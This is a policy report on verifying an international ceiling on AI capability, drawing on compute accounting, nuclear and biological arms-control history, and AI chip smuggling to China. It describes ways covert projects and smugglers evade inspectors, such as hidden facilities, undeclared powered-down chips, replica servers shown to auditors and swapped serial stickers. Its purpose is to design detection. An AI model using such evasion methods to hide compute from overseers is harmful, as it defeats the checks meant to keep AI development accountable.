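# Verifying that no one secretly exceeds a permanent ceiling on AI capability

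## What has to be verified, and for how long

A permanent ceiling on AI capability would be an agreement among states that no government, company or group may ever hold AI above a fixed level. No such agreement is in force, although researchers and campaign groups have drafted several. Verification means checking that the parties keep to the rule, and it has to work against a party determined to cheat. The most important case is a covert project, hidden from the other parties, to build or run AI above the ceiling. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that nations are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify, so doubts about detection could keep states from agreeing to a ceiling at all.

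### Why inspectors would count chips

A trained model is a file of numbers that fits on a few disks, and anyone who holds it can copy it. Looking at the file from outside does not reveal what the model can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that techniques for reading a model's inner workings are still too weak to prove much to another party. Testing the products that companies sell would not be enough either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that such tests miss every model kept private, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and doctor the answers.

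Most proposals therefore focus on computing power, or compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found four with numerical limits. The strict limits on training a single model range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip usually used as a reference, performs about 10¹⁵ of these a second at best, and a training run might get 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would pass the lowest limit in about three days, reach 10²⁵ in a month, and need roughly eight years to reach 10²⁷. Because chips differ, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the output of one H100.

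The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for monitoring compute. Strong models need it, and it is bulky enough to detect. A supplier can withhold it, which nobody can do with an algorithm that has already leaked. Inspectors can measure it. Finally, few firms make or own much of it, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues compared the alternatives and also favored compute, because electricity has too many other uses for inspectors to account for all of it, while data and algorithms take up almost no space.

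Electricity use is still a useful trace. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and cites an estimate that only about 500 data centers worldwide are above 10 megawatts. A large load narrows the search but does not identify what is running, since a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter can draw the same steady power day and night.

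Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much less is known about where the chips are, as Epoch's catalogue of large facilities covers only 15% of the total.

The main weakness of this approach is that it uses compute as a proxy for capability. As algorithms improve, the same chips can produce a more capable model, so a fixed ceiling on capability requires a compute limit that keeps falling.

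### Four claims, all of which must hold

Baker and colleagues offer the most useful breakdown of the inspectors' task. They call the party under inspection the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier, and they confine themselves to large-scale activity: thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Everything starts from declarations. Declared compute is the chips and data centers that their owner has reported to the other parties, and undeclared compute is whatever the owner has kept back. Suppose a state declares ten large data centers and reports what each has been doing. Four claims then need checking:

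- The reports are true, and the training and use that the state describes really happened that way.
- The reported activity complies. A state might honestly report a model that breaks the ceiling and hope that nobody notices. Checking this takes tests, and with them elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model is able to do.
- The ten data centers did nothing else. Inspectors would use compute accounting here, comparing the reported uses of a cluster with everything it could have done in the time.
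- There is no eleventh data center, nor a scattered collection of chips that amounts to one.

If all four claims hold, no large-scale violation can have taken place, unless a violator stayed just under the threshold on two claims at once and combined the pieces to exceed the overall threshold. Baker and colleagues propose preventing this with a buffer, for example by setting each separate threshold at half the overall one.

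A violator needs to defeat only one claim, and will pick the easiest. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three claims and a 20% chance of finding an eleventh data center, the regime's chance of catching a rational violator is about 20%. Spending money to raise the 90% to 99% would barely change that. Koopmanschap and Barten, who divide the problem slightly differently, conclude that the search for hidden facilities fails first as the equipment needed for a violation shrinks.

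Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. The first is security features inside the chips, which can issue attestations, or cryptographically signed statements about a chip's identity, location or activity. These features are hardware-enabled mechanisms, a term for features in or around a chip that report or limit what it does. The other layers are network taps that record or fingerprint the traffic on a data center's cables, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

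Unlike claims, layers back each other up. If each layer independently has a 20% chance of catching a violation, two layers together have a 36% chance and six have a 74% chance. Real layers would be less independent. For example, a small, loyal staff weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues also expect the chip-based and device-based layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done.

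Verification also depends heavily on access. National technical means are a state's own tools for watching others without their consent, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Other methods require the watched state to grant access. The most demanding of these is the challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspicious undeclared site. The first three claims concern places that inspectors already know about, but to check the fourth, they have to work out where to look.

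### Discovery in time

Verification succeeds only if it detects a violation early enough to change the outcome. Detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery, must therefore be shorter than breakout time, the time a covert project needs to gain an advantage that discovery can no longer undo.

Nuclear inspectors have used a version of this test for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" of material, roughly what a first bomb might take, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It then estimates the "conversion time" a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. This is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These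 estimates determine how often inspectors must check the material. They are deliberately pessimistic because the IAEA assumes that the violator has already built and tested every facility it needs.

AI has no such table. An equivalent based on the same pessimistic assumption would suppose that the chips are installed, the code is written and the staff are in place, and estimate how many weeks of training and use it would then take to gain a lasting advantage. That estimate depends on how much AI research AI systems can do by themselves. The research organisation Forethought works through one case in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of a proposed deal between the United States and China that would freeze software progress from about 2030 while the stock of chips keeps growing. The deal's designers estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway burst of AI-driven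 AI research about five times faster. With a hundred times more compute by 2033, a burst that would have taken a year takes about two weeks. By 2040, after roughly another hundredfold increase, it takes less than a day, so detection that needs several days would come too late.

These numbers are extrapolated a long way from one group's estimate of the fivefold speed-up, and they apply to a deal that lets the number of chips grow. A ceiling that also limited the number of chips would not shorten breakout time in this way. Even if the figures are wrong, what a ceiling permits helps determine how fast inspectors have to work.

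A yearly detection rate can seem adequate and still fail this test. If inspectors have a steady 20% chance per year of finding a project, they have a 49% chance of finding it within three years, but less than a 1% chance within two weeks.

### What silence proves

In most years of a successful regime, nobody would find a violation. How much should that reassure the other parties? The percentages below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation; nobody has measured the real ones.

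A covert project with a 20% risk of discovery each year has an 80% chance of remaining undiscovered after one year and about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) after ten. If half of all such projects were well hidden, with a risk of only 2% a year, about 82% of that half would remain undiscovered after ten years, as would about 46% of all the projects.

The average risk of detection in the first year is 11%, and if every project ran exactly that risk, 31% would survive ten years. More survive in a mix of clumsy and careful projects because inspectors catch the clumsy ones early. Careful projects make up 88% of the survivors. A record of successful catches may therefore make inspectors look more effective than they are. The same caution applies to the historical record of secret weapons programs, which contains only those that were discovered.

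Suspicion of a state should also fall the longer no covert project is discovered there. Suppose the evidence about 1,000 states is identical and 100 of them have a covert project, so the initial suspicion of each is 10%. At the 20% annual risk of discovery, 11 of those projects remain undiscovered after ten years, along with 900 innocent states. The suspicion of a state with a clean record is then 11 in 911, or about 1%. In the mixed case, 46 projects remain undiscovered, and the suspicion is still about 5%.

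| Yearly risk of discovery | Projects still hidden after 10 years | After 20 years | Suspicion after 10 silent years (from 10%) | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for all | 11% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% for half, 2% for half | 46% | 34% | 5% | 4% |
| 2% for all | 82% | 67% | 8% | 7% |

In the mixed case, a second decade in which inspectors find nothing lowers the probability of a secret project only from 5% to 4%, because almost every project they had a fair chance of finding would have turned up in the first decade.

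All of this assumes that a project either existed at the beginning or never will, but under a permanent ceiling a state can start one in any year. If each innocent state has a 1% chance a year of doing so, suspicion settles at the yearly chance of a start divided by the yearly chance of discovery, instead of falling toward zero. That level is 5% if the yearly chance of discovery is 20%, and 50% if it is 2%. In the second case, suspicion that began at 10% would climb to about 16% over ten years in which inspectors found nothing.

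More intensive inspection also produces more false accusations. If inspectors carry out 1,000 inspections a year and each has a 1% chance of wrongly indicating a violation, they will make about ten false accusations a year, or 500 in fifty years. Suppose one of the 1,000 sites really is in violation and an inspection has a 90% chance of detecting it. Inspectors would then get about eleven alarms a year, each with roughly a one in twelve chance of being real. A second check with its own independent 1% error rate would reduce false accusations to about one every ten years, but it would also lengthen the detection lag and give a real violator another chance to escape detection.

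*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that in 1977 an advisory group gave the IAEA numerical goals for significant quantity, detection time, detection probability and false alarm probability. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to an ambiguous finding by first requesting clarification, then opening a focused investigation, then making more intrusive checks at the site, and finally pausing the cluster temporarily or imposing a partial penalty. Each step takes days or weeks, so there is time for the whole sequence if breakout would take months.

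No calculation can settle how much uncertainty about compliance a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven, since seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty was tolerable. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection. Panda and McKeon (2026) argue more broadly in *Trust, but P(verify)* that missing technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification, but the main obstacles have been political.

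### What changes when the limit never expires

Arms treaties usually end. The 1987 treaty between Washington and Moscow on intermediate-range nuclear missiles lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019, and New START, which limited their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, as Global Security Review notes. An expiry date also gives the parties a set time to renegotiate and update the rules for new technology. A permanent ceiling needs another way to update its rules.

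A fixed ceiling becomes harder to verify as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement in AI chips' performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. If that pace held for ten years, the work of a 130-megawatt data center would need little more than one megawatt, an ordinary load for a mid-sized commercial site. Baker and colleagues think it probably unviable to prevent violations indefinitely when the limit is a specific amount of compute or a specific level of capability. They would use verification to gain time for defenders to study the newest capabilities before these spread. If defenders needed longer, states could keep the limit enforceable for longer with rules on chip manufacturing and perhaps on large algorithmic experiments, which Baker and colleagues consider costly. Their doubt about preventing violations indefinitely is the most serious objection to a permanent ceiling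 in the verification literature. It assumes that chips and methods will keep improving, so a permanent ceiling would probably have to restrain both, and inspectors would have to verify those restraints as well.

Detection improves too, but less steadily. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model the contest between hiding and detecting nuclear weapons programs. In their account, the tools that help a violator improve smoothly because commercial demand drives them, while detection tools improve in jumps, usually after a scandal. They assume that states begin secret bomb programs at a rate of 5% a year, or one every twenty years, and set detection to match the IAEA's target of about 90%. The chance of at least one undetected program within ten years is then 16% if the violator's tools double in power every three years, and 33% if they double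 every seven months. An early and generous upgrade of detection removes nearly all of the risk in the slow case and almost none in the fast one. Allison and Herzog present the model as an aid to reasoning, not a forecast, and several of its parameters are guesses. The contrast between the two cases is still relevant to AI, where progress has been fast.

Attention also fades. The IAEA reports that money for safeguards has not kept pace with demand, even though its mission has had broad support for half a century. Forethought raises the same worry about an AI deal, because presidents change and popular support for restraint may fade. A slow decline does more damage than it seems to. If the yearly chance of discovery starts at the same 20% but shrinks by a tenth of its value each year, as budgets tighten and good inspectors leave, a quarter of covert projects survive ten years instead of 11%.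 A constant 20% would eventually expose every project, but under the declining rate about 12% are never found.

Political scientists who study nuclear proliferation distinguish hiding (running a secret program) and sprinting (openly building a bomb as fast as possible) from hedging, in which a state builds up skill and equipment under legal cover and puts off the decision. A patient state could hedge against an AI ceiling by training engineers on permitted models and setting aside a few undeclared chips each year, switched off so that they draw no power and give off no heat. Nuclear inspectors call gradual theft "protracted diversion" and plan for it separately from sudden, large thefts. Under a ten-year treaty, such a state could avoid the risk of exposure by waiting for the limit to lapse. A permanent ceiling removes that option, but the state can still wait until inspectors are short of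 money or a rival is distracted. Allison and Herzog modeled states that respond to opportunity in this way, making up to four times as many attempts once concealment is clearly ahead of detection. In their fast case, this raised the chance of an undetected program within ten years from 33% to 76%.

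## Undeclared weapons programs: how they were hidden and found

Iraq, the Soviet Union and Iran each hid a large program from the other members of an arms treaty for about a decade or longer. Their cases are the best available evidence on whether inspectors would find an undeclared data center.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, which bound it not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check its declared nuclear material. Iraqi officials later said they turned to secret enrichment after Israel bombed the country's Osirak reactor in 1981. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written by two of the inspectors, puts the workforce at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, and the cost over ten years at perhaps $5–10 billion.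 *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists about twenty sites.

During this period, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq twice a year. They went to Tuwaitha, a research center where Iraq ran its declared reactors and, in other buildings, developed its enrichment machines. According to Thorne, they saw not much more than a quarter of the grounds. Their mandate covered declared material, so they had no routine right to inspect the rest of the site. The agency could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and no government had come forward with evidence about Iraq. Davis and Kay add that the IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

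Iraq also chose a method that nobody was looking for, electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions and separate the lighter ones from the heavier ones. The United States had used the method in the Manhattan Project and then dropped it, and most experts thought it obsolete. Iraq had cheap electricity to spare and improved the old design with modern computer controls. Export controls did not cover the necessary tools and electronics. Iraq ordered the huge iron magnet cores from Europe as rough castings, with specifications chosen to look harmless, and machined them at home. It decided against another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because the purchases might have attracted attention.

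The main plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris, had no air defenses or rings of fencing because the surrounding district was a military exclusion zone. An underground cable brought power to its 175-megawatt substation, which could supply roughly 135,000 H100s. At full output the plant would have made enough material for one or two bombs a year, but only 8 of its 70 planned separators were running when war began in January 1991. Davis and Kay judged that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, though they were not sure that its engineers could have brought all 70 machines up to specification.

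Iraq's program was exposed only because Iraq lost a war, and the evidence emerged gradually. During the war, an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya's largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. After the ceasefire, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. The first team, in May, found stripped and bulldozed buildings at Tarmiya. Iraq claimed the site was a transformer factory, but the team noticed that its power supply was far too big for one. During that visit, an Iraqi engineer defected and described a huge electromagnetic project. Veterans of the Manhattan Project's electromagnetic separation program studied the team's photographs of the buildings, while new aerial pictures showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs and driving them away.

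In Iraq, every inspection with six hours' notice or more had failed. On 28 June 1991 a team arrived at a military camp without notice. Guards stopped them at the gate, but inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues drove around the camp and photographed the convoy, and Iraqi security men shot at them. Nine days later Iraq declared its enrichment work, along with nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that the IAEA had not known about.

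That declaration was still incomplete, and Iraq denied any work on weapon design until October. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a 1998 summary by the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that Iraq released much more about its centrifuges and bomb design after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the weapons programs, left the country in August 1995. By then, inspectors had spent four years in Iraq with wider powers than any inspectorate had held before.

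### The Soviet biological program after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and producing germ weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it at once. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organization, to continue weapons work behind a real pharmaceutical business.

In *Nuclear blindness* (1999), Christopher Davis counts 52 Biopreparat sites and at least 50,000 employees at the peak, with perhaps 15,000 more in the Defense Ministry's own laboratories. Some of the 52 were only workshops, garages or cover operations. Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, mentions more than forty sites in his memoir *Biohazard*. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site.

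The West had a strong clue early on. In 1979 workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for hours. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the official Soviet toll as 66 deaths among 96 cases, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Natural anthrax almost always infects the skin, so an outbreak of inhaled anthrax should have raised suspicion. That same year a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous. Davis attributes this to the years after the United States gave up its own germ weapons in 1969, when Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their specialists retire, leaving few people who could interpret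 such a clue.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, supplied the proof when he defected to the West in 1989. A British and American team made a first, secret visit to Biopreparat facilities in January 1991. Alibek defected in 1992, the year President Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation, when the program had run for nearly two decades.

Defectors could describe only the parts of a program they had been close to. Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that almost everything outsiders know comes from Biopreparat's civilian staff, who were not cleared for high-level decisions. The Soviet records remain secret, and the officers who ran the military side have spoken only to deny it. Later Russian officials have again called the program purely defensive.

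The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, yet no senior insider gave it away until 1989. If it averaged half its peak staff from 1973 until then, its employees put in about 520,000 person-years before that defection. At the same rate, a covert project with 1,000 staff could expect one such defector about every five centuries. The comparison is crude because it rests on one case, and because Soviet scientists could rarely travel, whereas staff at an AI company in an open society have more ways to speak out. Still, inspectors should not count on a defector arriving in time, especially if automation lets covert projects run with fewer people.

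### Natanz

Iran, also an NPT member, began work in 1985 on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward. Engineers tested them at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. Around 2000, Iran began building a plant near the town of Natanz, with underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges. There is no staff count comparable to Iraq's.

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, described Iran's uranium enrichment site at Natanz at a press conference in Washington. Western intelligence agencies had probably been watching it already. Independent analysts then matched the description to commercial satellite images, and the IAEA's director general visited in February 2003, about 17 years after the centrifuge program began.

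The inspectors had missed Natanz partly because of a gap in the rules. Iran's agreement required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so it could lawfully dig the halls and install the machines without informing anyone. But Iran clearly violated the agreement by not reporting the uranium it used for tests at the workshop in Tehran. Iran refurbished the workshop before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found particles of enriched uranium.

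A ceiling on AI could repeat this mistake if states had to declare a data center only when its chips began to run. A state could then finish the building, power supply and cooling in secret, leaving inspectors very little time.

### Is the record good or bad?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews fifty years of nuclear inspections under three kinds of treaty: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and related regional treaties, the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, and the test bans. The strongest system in wide use in each group had no known major failures, but the weaker systems that came before had several.

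The older NPT safeguards worked well at the places they covered. As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to take a bomb's worth of material out of a facility under full safeguards. States that wanted to cheat did so at places the safeguards didn't cover. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the NPT. Safeguards missed the secret work in six of them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. The exception was North Korea, where the first inspections showed that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. None of the seven had a bomb while still a member, although North Korea built one after withdrawing.

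Baker counts a failure when the verification system missed a serious violation that came to light some other way. Baker concedes that this count omits undiscovered violations, but expects them to be few. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, which they gain only if others know about the weapons. Of the ten states known to have built them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. A change of government can also expose old programs.

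This reply is much weaker for AI, because a state that secretly held a model above the ceiling could use it for research, hacking or planning without showing it to anyone, and would lose much of that benefit by boasting about it. The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer precedent, since the Soviet government kept it more secret than its nuclear weapons and got no prestige from it.

The clean record is also based on very little data. Baker finds only one state, Iran, known to have pursued a weapon under the strongest NPT system, and inspectors did detect undeclared activity there. A system that catches only one violator in three would still have a one-in-three chance of a perfect record after a single attempt. The missile treaties with extensive inspections produced one accusation of serious secret cheating. The United States made it 26 years after the treaty in question took effect,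 charging Russia with testing a banned missile.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

According to Baker, the negotiators designed the original safeguards around declared sites for three reasons. They expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, they thought a complete nuclear fuel industry was beyond most states, and they believed governments would never let inspectors roam their territory. The first assumption proved wrong in Iraq, and the other two gradually became outdated. Many of the assumptions behind a permanent inspectorate will also stop being true during its lifetime.

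After 1991 the IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as wiping surfaces for traces of uranium. It then drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. A state that accepts it must also report every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines and centrifuge factories, and any nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, and a state that cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way.

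Requiring states to declare more of their facilities helps even when a state lies. If inspectors find a centrifuge workshop that the state never listed, the omission is evidence of a weapons program, because there is rarely a peaceful reason to hide one. An undeclared data center could likewise be evidence that a state is breaking a ceiling on AI, but only if nearly all data centers had to be declared, because companies today have ordinary commercial reasons to keep quiet about where their chips are.

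Even with the protocol, the IAEA cannot reliably find secret sites by itself. Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable, and that inspectors contribute by checking the tips and making the result credible to other governments. The checking is slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force had undeclared activity, and the figure before the pandemic was similar. States can also stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in 2021.

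### Seven inspections, three, or none

Detection improved most for nuclear tests, where governments had argued most over inspections. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year reflected the limits of seismographs at the time. Daley adds that governments also worried that an inspector might see more than the site of a suspected test.

Seismologists later became much better at telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. Baker reports that a network of about 300 stations, which also monitors sound in air and water and samples the air for radioactive traces, detected all six of North Korea's known tests. North Korea announced those tests, so they did not show how well the network would detect a small bomb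 muffled in a large cavity. Even so, a state could hope to hide a far smaller range of explosions now than in 1963. If the two sides had settled on three inspections, or even none, their agreement would have become safer over time.

Political progress was slower. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, and an on-site inspection under it would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

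Accepting weak inspections now in the hope of better sensors later would be a riskier bet for an AI ceiling than for a nuclear test ban. A one-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as hard today as it did in 1963, but the power needed for a given amount of computation falls every year, so better sensors would first have to make up for a weaker signal.

### How much doubt to live with

Two recent essays draw nearly opposite lessons from this history. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance, which is less demanding than a ceiling. He warns that solving one verification problem tends to worsen another. Access that reassures one side may expose the other's secrets, but limiting access to protect those secrets leaves doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis of the data would catch more cheating, but it would also let inspectors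 infer more about matters outside the deal. Domestic opponents can cite any remaining doubt to demand more access, which would again put secrets at risk.

Panda and McKeon start from the same doubt and urge governments to tolerate some of it. American planners feared a Soviet first strike throughout the Cold War, regardless of the evidence. Panda and McKeon see the same habit forming around AI, where people fear a rogue superintelligence or a rival crossing some threshold first. They argue that good verification means not planning for the worst case.

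Iraq supports both views. Before 1991 governments and experts underestimated its weapons programs, and one with 27,000 people went unrecognized. Afterwards they overestimated the programs, and Iraq's earlier lies made its later, truer denials hard to believe. In 1998 the IAEA had no indication that Iraq could still make bomb material, but it correctly noted that this did not prove the ability was gone. Davis wrote a year later that UN inspectors had no confidence that Iraq had given up germ weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly because of such suspicions, and their search teams found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program.

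Panda and McKeon's advice seems right for a limit with a wide margin, where governments could recover from missing one violation. It is harder to follow where breakout might take weeks. Governments could make tolerance easier by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one, as Daley's imagined deal requires.

### How far chips resemble uranium

Baker concludes that, with the right preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying limits on AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The most important preparations are inspection methods that protect secrets and a modest early system that states can later expand. Gibbons (2026) distrusts the comparison itself, arguing in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. To assess the comparison, it helps to consider the features of fissile material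 (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosion) one at a time.

The strongest parallel between nuclear weapons and advanced AI is that both depend on an input that is hard to obtain. Getting the material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and designing the bomb is comparatively easy, so inspectors track the material. Advanced chips are similarly hard to make and come from very few factories. They are in one respect easier to account for, because inspectors can number and count them individually, whereas a processing plant holds uranium and plutonium as liquids, powders and residues in pipes. The IAEA's sampling methods, which aim for a 90–95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material, should also work well for a warehouse of chips.

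Each year, algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips needed to exceed a fixed AI capability. The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb does not shrink in this way, although critics say the IAEA's figure for it is too high by a factor of two to eight.

Late inspections are also less useful for AI than they were in Iraq or Iran, because AI training leaves fewer lasting traces. Uranium gives off radiation and leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, even in a workshop that the owner has stripped and repainted. Chips draw power and give off heat only while they are running. After they are removed, heavy cabling in an empty hall may suggest what was there, as Tarmiya's substation did, but floor samples will not show which model the owner trained.

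The strategic setting also differs. Daley limits the comparison to method. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because both sides accepted parity and mutual vulnerability. A state that expected AI to give it a lasting monopoly would not have that reason for restraint.

Inspectors could also undo much of a nuclear violation. By February 1994 the IAEA had removed all known weapon-usable material from Iraq. The scientists kept their knowledge, but without material they could not build a bomb. A trained model is more like a germ culture, which is small, easy to hide and able to multiply. In 1999 Davis was still asking what had happened to the Soviet seed stocks. A state caught exceeding an AI ceiling could surrender all its chips and still keep a copy of the model.

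## Undeclared chips: smuggling and secret production

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to export advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. These controls are the only large attempt so far to keep AI chips away from places where a government does not want them, and smugglers have had four years to find ways around them. Although the controls were not designed to verify a treaty, they are the closest thing to a trial run for inspectors who would one day count chips as the IAEA counts uranium.

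### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allow.

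Half of the estimate is based on chips that left the legal supply chain outside China. Indictments and press investigations describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. In the larger case, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went, so Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all of them having reached China.

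Epoch AI then discounts the allegations, because courts have tested few of them, and divides the result by its guess at the share of all smuggling that has been detected. Its central guess is 25%, with a range of 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. It based this partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The total depends heavily on this guess. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged chips really arrived, the total is about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

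The other half of the estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells per year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for companies that import without a dealer. This gives 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the half based on diversion.

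The agreement between the two results is weaker support than it seems, because they share several cases. Averaging them also narrows the published range by treating their errors as independent. The separate ranges run from 180,000 to 2.3 million. A think-tank report, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), gave a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year. But Epoch AI adapted its dealer model from CNAS, so this is not independent confirmation either.

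### Trade records, trackers and spot checks

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched public records for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had no credentials, and the chips were a small part of multimillion-dollar contracts. C4ADS also found 50 chip shipments in Southeast Asian trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that moved through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

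Those 50 shipments were worth about 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only shipments whose documents named the chip, so it expects the true volume to be much larger. For an earlier investigation with the *New York Times*, it had to go through more than 100,000 procurement documents. Searching records is better for finding leads than for estimating totals. It yields the names of buyers and shippers, and company filings then helped C4ADS examine who owns Megaspeed.

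*U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities hid tracking devices in selected shipments already under investigation, usually in the packaging. Some devices were as big as a smartphone and others were much smaller. *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that smugglers now routinely check for trackers and sometimes remove them. A tracker can help prove in court where a suspicious shipment went, but this approach misses shipments that nobody suspected. If investigators put trackers in randomly chosen shipments and smugglers failed to find them, investigators would get a direct measurement of how many shipments are diverted, which nobody has now.

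Inspectors can also visit the buyer and count its chips, but the Super Micro case shows that this can fail badly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's March 2026 press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. The department alleges that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

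When auditors came, the conspirators allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replica servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. In December, on the eve of a US government inspection, a camera filmed a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Of the other two defendants, one has pleaded not guilty and one is at large.

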